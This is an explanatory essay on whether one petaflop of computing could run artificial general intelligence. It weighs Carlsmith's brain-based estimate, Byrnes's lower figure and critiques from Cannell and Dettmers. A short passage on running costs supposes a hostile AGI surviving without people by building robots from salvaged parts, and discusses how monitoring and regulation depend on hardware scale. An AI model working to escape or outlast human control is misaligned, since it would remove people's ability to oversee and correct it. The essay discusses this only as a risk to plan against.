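# Is one petaflop enough to run artificial general intelligence?

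## What it means to say that one petaflop is enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Nobody knows how large a computer such a system would need, and published estimates differ by many powers of ten. A common figure is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, or one petaflop, which is roughly what a single graphics processor (GPU) in a data center can do. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that a petaflop is enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a lower estimate of one gaming computer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast when Byrnes wrote was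 about 300 petaflops. These people disagree about the brain and about future software, but they also mean different things by "enough".

### The unit, and the machines that reach it

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format much like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A one-petaflop machine performs 10^15 of them each second, which would take a person doing one a second about 32 million years. People often confusingly write "flops" for both the rate and a total amount of work. A petaflop is a rate, and a machine that sustains it for a day performs a total of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

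The first supercomputer to reach a petaflop was Roadrunner, which IBM developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to the laboratory's 2008 fact sheet, *Roadrunner*, the machine sustained 1.026 petaflops on May 26 of that year, at 74.5% efficiency, and the whole project cost about $120 million. The laboratory put its power draw at 2.345 megawatts. Efficiency here is the rate a real program achieves divided by the peak rate, which the arithmetic units would reach if they never had to wait for data. Roadrunner's peak rate, the kind of figure chipmakers advertise, was therefore nearly 1.4 petaflops.

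Precision matters more than efficiency here. Roadrunner used double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry to multiply, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a range of rates for its H100 data-center GPU and for the newer Rubin GPU. The table also includes the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate.

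| Machine | Number format | FLOP/s | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 64-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 | achieved |
| RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | peak |
| H100 | 64-bit | 3.4 × 10^13 | peak |
| H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | peak |
| H100 | 8-bit | 4.0 × 10^15 | peak, with sparsity |
| Rubin | 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | peak |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10^15 | peak |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 5.0 × 10^16 | peak, with sparsity |

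A figure "with sparsity" counts certain multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which doubles the H100's figure. The Rubin chip is no faster than the H100 at 64 bits. The growth has come in the short formats, which suit neural networks. NVIDIA says, for example, that the H100's 8-bit arithmetic maintains accuracy for large language models.

The same chip can be rated at a thirtieth of a petaflop or at fifty petaflops, depending on which line of its data sheet one reads. People often say that one data-center GPU offers a petaflop, referring to the 16-bit rate of an H100. NVIDIA also advertises the DGX Spark, a 1.2-kilogram desktop computer, at "up to 1 petaFLOP", and its online store has listed the machine at $4,699. According to PNY's *NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a supplier's data sheet, that petaflop is a theoretical 4-bit rate with sparsity. The figure therefore does not mean that the DGX Spark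 and Roadrunner are equally powerful.

Carlsmith deliberately sets most of these complications aside by assuming that there is enough memory, communication and everything else besides arithmetic to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. He warns that his numbers therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient. Memory in particular may be a tighter limit than arithmetic.

### Running a system and training it

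A petaflop is a proposed estimate of the computing power needed to run a finished AGI. Training, the process that produces the finished system from data, is separate and usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. In principle, a petaflop machine running at its peak rate could label 100,000 pictures a second with the trained network, but would take nearly three hours to train it. Hardware that can run an AGI could be on sale decades before anyone has enough computing power to train one. The software could also be missing for reasons that more hardware would not fix.

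It is uncertain how much more computation it would take to train an AGI than to run one. Byrnes notes that raising a human from birth to become a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for AI systems at perhaps several hundred million, which Byrnes takes to be an extrapolation from language models. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. If the human ratio applied to AGI, a machine able to run an AGI could also train one in a tolerable time. He adds that the gap may matter less than it seems, because he expects somebody to leak the trained system eventually, and adapting an existing system takes much less computation than training a new one.

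### Why the running cost matters

The computing power needed to run an AGI determines who could operate one after somebody has built it. Byrnes thinks regulation and monitoring could more plausibly prevent anyone from building a dangerous system if the software needs thousands of high-end GPUs in one place than if it fits on a gaming computer. He reports that people, mostly private individuals, had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards by early 2023. He also asks whether a hostile AGI could survive without people to run the power stations and chip factories. A few robots with salvaged parts, a solar cell and one server might manage to build more robots, but he says this story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 GPUs to control it.

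If someone develops the software for AGI when the world already has far more hardware than the software needs, copies could run on existing chips almost at once. Writers on AI call this surplus of hardware a "compute overhang". NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data center lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 16-bit rate of 160,000 petaflops. If one petaflop runs one human-level system at human speed, that site could run 160,000 of them at peak rates.

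Some people conclude that it would be safer to reach AGI early, before the overhang grows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that shorter timelines probably mean a slower takeoff for this reason. Byrnes replies that if a gaming computer is enough to run AGI, the overhang already exists and the argument for hurrying is very weak. His reply seems right about access, since a great many people own such a computer, but it is less convincing about scale, because each new data center still adds to the number of copies that could run on the first day.

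Byrnes also considers reasons to ignore the question. One is that a larger AGI will presumably always be more capable than a smaller one, so one might care only about the balance between careful actors with large clusters and careless ones with small computers. He replies that designing a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of ability, and that powerful institutions often fail to guard against such threats even when they could. Another reason is that the earliest AGIs may be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest existing clusters, and the world will have changed by the time anyone has shrunk them to fit on a gaming computer. Byrnes thinks a startup or a university group might build AGI first, since researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. The history of large language models is some evidence against this, as the most capable ones have come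 from companies with very large clusters.

### Sufficient, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what a brain can tell us about computers. A town wants to know whether it has enough bricks to build a bridge over its river, and it has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick and the townspeople count 100,000 bricks in it, they know that 100,000 is enough. They don't know the minimum, because a cleverer design might use a tenth as many. If the old bridge is steel, they can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. But asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until someone specifies what the equivalence is for.

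The brain is only one example of a system with general intelligence, so a count of its activity can at best show that some amount of computing power is sufficient. A sound estimate at or below 10^15 FLOP/s supports the claim that a petaflop is enough, but a sound estimate of 10^18 does not refute it, since a program that works differently from the brain might need much less. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that no program could achieve general intelligence with a petaflop, and a count of neural signals cannot show that by itself.

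Some tasks may be exceptions. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If so, how much computation the brain uses would be evidence of the minimum those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

He finds that people use "equivalent" in at least four ways. They may mean the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, or by a method that resembles the brain's. They may mean the FLOP/s needed by a system that real engineers and training runs could find. Or they may mean a looser analogy with the way engineers rate computers. Whether somebody can find the system matters a great deal in practice, because a petaflop could be enough for some ideal program that nobody ever writes.

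### Which AGI, how fast, and how long after the discovery

Carlsmith's standard is the ability to perform every cognitive task that a human brain can perform, judged only by inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require consciousness. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing the code within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. The computing budget has to be enough to match a brain that can do any one of these tasks, but not a single mind that is the world's best at everything at once.

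Byrnes asks for a system that can invent science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found both game theory and modern computing. The Metaculus question requires only that a system pass a defined test of human parity, which Byrnes considers a much lower bar. Yet the Metaculus forecast of the computing power needed is thousands of times as high as his estimate. Byrnes speculates that a very large language model with a few additions might pass the test by brute force, using a great deal of computation, whereas a system at von Neumann's level would require new ideas that might also reduce the computation it needs. A comparison of the two estimates should therefore consider that different kinds of program may meet each standard.

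FLOP/s is a rate, so a system that needs five petaflops to run at human speed needs one petaflop to run at a fifth of that speed, provided it fits in the machine's memory. That might be useful for research or programming, but it would not be for driving a car. Byrnes's main claim is about full human speed, and he also makes a weaker one about a 2033 gaming computer that would run an AGI at 20% of human speed or better.

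The answer also depends on the date, because first versions of a program are usually wasteful. Byrnes asks what an AGI would need about three years after the method becomes widely known, and Metaculus asks what it would need five years after the first demonstration. If the first AGI needed 100 petaflops and engineers reduced that to one within three years, a petaflop would not be enough at first but would be enough by the end of that period. With no time limit, the estimates can become very small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said that he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI on a home computer from 1995, though he thought that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand.

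### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Most of the estimates start from the human brain, which contains somewhat under 100 billion neurons, cells specialized for sending and receiving signals. Each neuron has branches called dendrites, which collect incoming signals, and a long fiber called an axon, which carries signals away. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that push the next neuron toward firing or away from it. Modelers often represent the size of this push with a single number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with experience, which is a large part of how the brain learns.

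That account leaves out a good deal, including chemical signals that spread widely through the tissue and the possible role of glia, the brain's other cells. It is hard to establish how much of this detail a working program would need. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

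Experts' estimates depend a lot on where they place the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some start with simple neuron models that have had some success, and want strong reasons to add anything. Others start with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and want strong evidence before leaving anything out. Neither group can yet give the other the evidence it wants, and their estimates for the same brain can differ by several powers of ten.

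## Counting the signals between neurons

The most common way to estimate how much computing the brain does is to count the signals between its neurons and multiply by the number of operations a computer would need for each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, and his version gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He reasons that a process inside a neuron can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals as the neuron does would therefore do the neuron's job, even if it left out most of the cell's chemistry. A computer running such a model for every cell involved could perform the same task as the brain.

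Carlsmith lists similar earlier calculations by Ralph Merkle in 1989, Nick Bostrom in 1998, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Max Tegmark in 2017, among others, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations a second. The results differ mainly because the calculations used different synapse counts and firing rates. He warns that because they all share one method, none of them is a good guide if that method is wrong.

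### Synapses, spikes and operations

Carlsmith's basic unit is one spike arriving at one synapse. A neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses produces 1,000 of these events each time it fires. He multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate to get the total number of events per second.

Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometers across, which makes them visible only with an electron microscope, and because they start to decay shortly after death. Eric Kandel and colleagues, in a standard neuroscience textbook, give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. With roughly 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the range Carlsmith uses. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

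Recordings from living animals usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates took 100 as the average, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high.

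Carlsmith gives the most weight to a calculation based on energy use, since neurons use energy for every spike. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When Lennie deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses, the figure rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses each second. If the true average were 10, the top of his final range would be ten times higher.

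The remaining factor is how many FLOP each of these events takes. In the simplest model, a program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. It doesn't need a multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the addition, because studies he cites estimate that a synapse's strength holds a few bits of information.

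Real synapses release their chemicals with some randomness, and the effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over time. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who works on brain-inspired electronics, budgeted 40 FLOP per spike for this rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his upper figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate and leave room for possible omissions. The low estimate is 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high estimate is 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP per spike = 10^17 FLOP/s.

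This calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time-step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several FLOP. Carlsmith sees no need to spend operations on a weight that isn't changing, but he accepts that the total could rise by a few powers of ten if he is wrong.

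### Firing decisions, learning and other signals

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires, which Carlsmith calls the firing decision. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may need to check each neuron a thousand times a second, even if it fires once a second or less. These extra checks can offset the smaller number of neurons, so the compute for firing decisions may not be negligible.

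Carlsmith's estimates for firing decisions depend on the neuron model. The simple units in artificial neural networks add up their inputs and set any negative total to zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 of them need 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the electric currents that produce a spike, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are probably more than is needed, and he treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default. The range is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It could be lower if, as Paul Christiano suggested to him, a program can collect inputs for a while and then calculate all the spikes for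 that period at once. It could be much higher if the branching dendrites also do complicated processing.

Learning takes additional compute, though some of the changes it involves are too rare to add much. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the small spines on dendrites, where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Faster changes require more compute. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and Carlsmith estimates that each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, with several interacting variables in each synapse, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

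Based on these examples and experts' opinions, Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested to him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

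He adds nothing substantial for the brain's other signals. Most chemicals that spread through brain tissue act slowly and on whole groups of cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would be less than twice as large.

Carlsmith rounds to powers of ten, so he keeps 10^13 to 10^17 as the range for the total. This rounding is harmless for most purposes, but it matters a little for a claim about one petaflop, because allowing 10^15 each for synapses, firing decisions and learning gives three petaflops.

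### Why the midpoint is a petaflop

When an estimate is uncertain by several powers of ten, it makes sense to use its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The midpoint of 10^13 and 10^17 is 10^15, or one petaflop. Multiplying the midpoints of the three factors (about 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, 0.32 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike) gives the same figure. An ordinary average of the two ends would be about 50 petaflops, because it depends almost entirely on the larger number.

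The midpoint depends on where Carlsmith placed the ends of his range. It would have been about three petaflops if he had allowed up to 1,000 FLOP per spike instead of 100, or up to 10 spikes a second instead of 1. His median for the kind of brain model he examined most closely is also around 10^15, but he describes his conclusions as a subjective synthesis of the evidence, so the exact match with the midpoint shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

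The full range of four powers of ten overstates the uncertainty from the three factors. The total is as low as 10^13 only if the synapse count, the firing rate and the computation per spike are all at the bottom of their ranges, and as high as 10^17 only if all three are at the top. To illustrate, suppose each range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. (Carlsmith does not attach these probabilities to the ranges.) Suppose also that the errors are independent and log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve.

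Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. When independent bell curves add, the width of the result is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. The three ranges span 1, 1 and 2 powers of ten, so the product spans

√(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 powers of ten.

The 90% interval is centered on 10^15 FLOP/s and runs from roughly 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. On these assumptions, one petaflop has an even chance of being enough, and ten petaflops have about a 91% chance. The interval might be narrower still, since the synapse count and the firing rate probably aren't independent. Carlsmith notes that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have the energy for its neurons to fire at the higher rates.

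However, this narrower interval accounts for uncertainty about the three numbers but not about whether multiplying them is the right calculation. If a program must update every synapse each millisecond, the requirement is at least 10^17 FLOP/s, far above the top of the interval. Anyone who gives that possibility a 10% chance needs a 90% interval that extends to at least 10^17, however precisely biologists measure the synapse count and the firing rate.

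### Carlsmith's verdict and the experts behind it

Carlsmith thinks a petaflop is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at less than 10%. The first judgment is slightly more favorable than the even odds in the illustration above. He sees reasons within the mechanistic method for both higher and lower estimates, and finds the reasons for lower ones stronger. The second judgment relies partly on a physical argument from the brain's energy use.

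He consulted more than 30 experts, including neuroscientists, physicists and computer scientists, and published notes from the conversations with their approval. Some were sympathetic to the range of 10^13 to 10^17, and others were more skeptical. Many told him that views on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or a wish for one's research to be important.

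Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, admits that he did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. He spoke to people who worked on something relevant and were willing to talk to him, some of whom were recommended by other interviewees or had a connection to his professional circle. He says these selection effects plausibly favor people who expect lower requirements. Dario Amodei, an AI developer who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now heads the AI company Anthropic, prompted the investigation with some arguments of this kind and suggested modeling a synapse as a single addition.

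The bias probably affects some parts of the estimate more than others. The synapse count and firing rate come from measurements, which don't depend on whom Carlsmith interviewed. But he relied heavily on expert opinion for the amount of computation needed for each spike and for learning, so interviewing different experts could have changed those figures and the conclusion.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

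In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and revises each factor downward.

He begins with the number of synapses, and considers 10^14 a much better guess than 10^15. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds up several quantities. That calculation also counts every neuron as having thousands of synapses, which is true of the pyramidal cells in the cortex but not of all neurons in the brain.

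He then argues that 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1. The average should be taken over synapses, so neurons with more synapses count for more. The fastest-firing cells are small and count for little. These two changes lower the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses a second.

Finally, he allows 1 FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. He cites a theory that the dendrites of a pyramidal cell do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. That might take much less than one FLOP per spike, though he suspects that real dendrites do other things too.

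| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^14 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | closer to 0.1 than to 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | at most 10^14 |

Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s, about what an RTX 4090 gaming card can do, "a very conservative upper bound". He expects programmers who understand how the brain learns to program that method directly on a chip, which should take far less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. He suggests, admittedly without justification, that this might reduce the computation by a factor of 100. He also points out that some of the brain's computation goes to things like smell, and that evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to science.

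The first two revisions look reasonable. Multiplying the AI Impacts synapse count by Lennie's rate for the cortex gives 3 to 5 × 10^13 spikes through synapses per second, which is within Byrnes's range. The third is much less certain. With Byrnes's spike count and Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike, the total could still be as high as ten petaflops.

Byrnes also sets aside no separate computation for deciding when neurons fire. Running Izhikevich's model for every neuron would take more than ten times his ceiling. The ceiling therefore holds only if a program can avoid checking every neuron every millisecond, or if understanding the brain's methods saves about as much computation as he expects. He reports that David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher Carlsmith also consulted, argued for a much higher figure of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP per second for 10^14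 synapses.

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, based on this calculation and a separate argument about memory. He gives 85% for his weaker claim about a 2033 gaming computer. He reaffirmed both figures in June 2024, after correcting two mistakes in his argument about memory. He worries most that AI researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with an enormous amount of computation.

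### Sparse signals on a dense machine

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, largely accepts Byrnes's count of signals. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that each synapse is active about once every two seconds and does the equivalent of fewer than ten operations each time. He also writes that a single GPU from 2021 has the computing power for a brain-sized circuit running at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory. He objects to the next step in Byrnes's argument, from the number of operations to a particular graphics card.

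A GPU reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and it processes every entry. The brain's connections are sparse, meaning most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them. A grid of the connections in a patch of cortex, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one, is therefore mostly zeros, which the GPU multiplies anyway. Cannell estimates that such grids would need at least ten times as many entries as there are real synapses, or 10^15 in all. Updating them 100 times a second takes 10^17 operations a second. By his count, only about 10^14 of those operations would carry real signals, so the GPU would do about a thousand multiplications for each useful one.

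He adds that even this rate is out of reach when simulating a single brain. GPUs are fast when they use each number they read from memory many times, but simulating one brain uses each weight only once per update, so the card would spend most of its time waiting for memory. He concludes that a model with 10^14 synapses would need about 100 RTX 4090 cards. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI systems, got a similar rate with a different calculation, multiplying 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second.

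Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He regards the waste on zeros as an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain's work, and notes that some newer chips are designed to skip them. Software can skip them too. In a large simulation of the cortex in 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated their neurons on a regular clock but updated a synapse only when a spike arrived. Cannell's point is therefore compatible with the brain's work requiring no more than 10^14 or 10^15 useful operations a second, but it does show that a GPU's peak rate can be a poor guide to how much of that work the GPU could do. The H100's sparsity feature only doubles its rate, far short of a factor of a thousand.

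Byrnes replies that a program doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. For example, if the cortex represents something by activating a random, sparse set of neurons, a computer could store a serial number instead. He also suspects that a programmer could replace each minicolumn, a group of about 100 closely linked neurons in the cortex, with a single unit that does the same job. The brain may need so many parts only because neurons are slow and can do only a few kinds of operations.

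Byrnes also doubts that the brain's large, sparse circuits save it any computation. He compares them with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which he says uses roughly 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it. He considers this similar to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it deals with language and concepts, that thought would take the brain 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell replied with estimates of 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP for the brain and about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3, which are roughly equal. We can't conclude much from either calculation, because nobody knows how much of a human thought one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to.

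If the software has to keep the brain's irregular connections, Cannell's objection is strong and a single gaming card is very unlikely to be enough. The objection is much weaker if programmers can rearrange the same computation into dense blocks, but nobody has yet written such a program for the whole cortex.

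## Detailed neuron simulations and the brain's energy limit

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from fairly simple models of neurons. Some people think these models leave out most of what a neuron does, and that a petaflop is therefore far too little. Their estimates reach 10^21 FLOP/s or more, so simulating one brain would take at least a million petaflop machines.

### Three levels of detail

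In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. They used "emulation" to mean a copy of a particular brain that is accurate enough to behave as the original would. The consensus at a workshop they held was that one of three levels of detail would probably be enough.

| Level | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s | In petaflops |
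|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages in many small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Metabolome | the same, plus the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10 billion |

Even the lowest level needs ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond, which he considers unnecessary, would take about that much. An emulation also has to preserve one person's memories and habits, which an AGI does not need to do, so the figures could be right for copying a brain but much too high for AGI. They matter here only if general intelligence depends on the details that the higher levels add.

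### Dettmers's estimate

Tim Dettmers, who works on deep learning, argued in a 2015 blog post that it depends on at least some of them. He put the computing needed to run the brain's algorithms at no less than 10^21 FLOP/s. Much of this comes from dendritic spikes, which are electrical pulses that start in a neuron's dendrites. They can affect neighboring branches, and they may or may not make the whole neuron fire. In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021), Byrnes goes through the calculation factor by factor:

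8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time-steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × 250 dendritic branches × 5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The 250 branches are 50 dendrites with five branches each. The two remaining fives allow for effects that fade slowly, so each calculation uses the last five states of a synapse and the last five of a branch.

Byrnes objects mainly to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. That would require a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. He thinks a program could first add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches. This would take 10,000 plus 250 operations instead of 10,000 times 250, or about 240 times fewer.

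Byrnes makes a similar objection to the two fives. A program can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step, so it doesn't need to revisit all 25 combinations of past states. He also notes that most synapses haven't received a spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, he thinks Dettmers's estimate is about 50,000 times too high. Correcting for that would give 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 20 petaflops, but Byrnes asks readers not to treat this as his own estimate, since he was only criticizing Dettmers's.

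These objections seem right­, since a tree of branches doesn't need a calculation for every pair of its parts.

 

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a related limit on how much computation dendrites can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each one takes one FLOP, and that calculating the response to the total takes 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP. If the same inputs go to 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 of them and responds to the total, the model needs 1,120 FLOP. Since a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate dendrites would multiply the FLOP needed by only about 11.

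Carlsmith points out a gap in this limit. It compares two models that both process every input at every time-step, whereas his own estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If a program has to check 100 branches of every neuron each millisecond, at 10 FLOP a check, simulating the brain's dendrites alone takes 10^17 FLOP/s. Several experts told him that a handful of branches per neuron would probably be enough. But Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites in living animals spiked 5 to 10 times as often as the cell bodies. That would use a lot of energy, which suggests that the spikes do something important. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to determine when a neuron fires.

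### A deep network for one neuron

In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical pyramidal cell from the cell's inputs. Carlsmith, citing their 2020 preprint, reports that they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer to do this accurately.

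Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage already present in the dendrite. When the researchers removed their contribution from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much compute the larger network needs. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The network does this every millisecond, and each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, so simulating one neuron takes roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons would therefore take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or two million petaflops.

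This is the best experimental evidence for a very high figure, but it is evidence about how much computation it takes to predict a neuron's behavior. The networks had to match the cell's voltage and the timing of its individual spikes very closely, and a brain may be able to do its work with much less precision. The researchers expected that a smaller network could do the same job. The networks were also predicting a computer model of a cell, so the result depends on how well that model represents a living one.

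A neuron also doesn't necessarily have the abilities of the network that predicts it. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a living neuron to recognize handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a neuron could learn the task.

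### Simulating a whole cortex

Researchers can now simulate millions of neurons in detail. In 2020, a model from the Allen Institute in Seattle had about 52,000 detailed neurons from the mouse visual cortex, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In 2025, the institute and several Japanese partners simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had 9 million neurons, according to the project's paper by Kuriyama and colleagues. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners, reports 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions.

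According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the program divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the ions and voltages in each. This is close to the electrophysiology level in Sandberg and Bostrom's report. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes at an estimated 7.31 petaflops. That is less than 2% of the more than 400 petaflops that GeekWire, a technology news site, gives for Fugaku.

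*Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post, reports that the simulation took about 32 seconds to compute each simulated second. If that is correct, simulating the mouse cortex in real time would take 32 × 7.31, or about 230 petaflops. Dividing by 9 million neurons gives 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, close to the figure for Beniaguev's network.

With the same amount of computation per neuron, simulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and simulating all 86 billion neurons in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21. The second figure is probably too high even for this kind of simulation, because most neurons outside the cortex are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. With present methods, a detailed simulation of a human brain would need hundreds of thousands of times the computing power of a petaflop machine.

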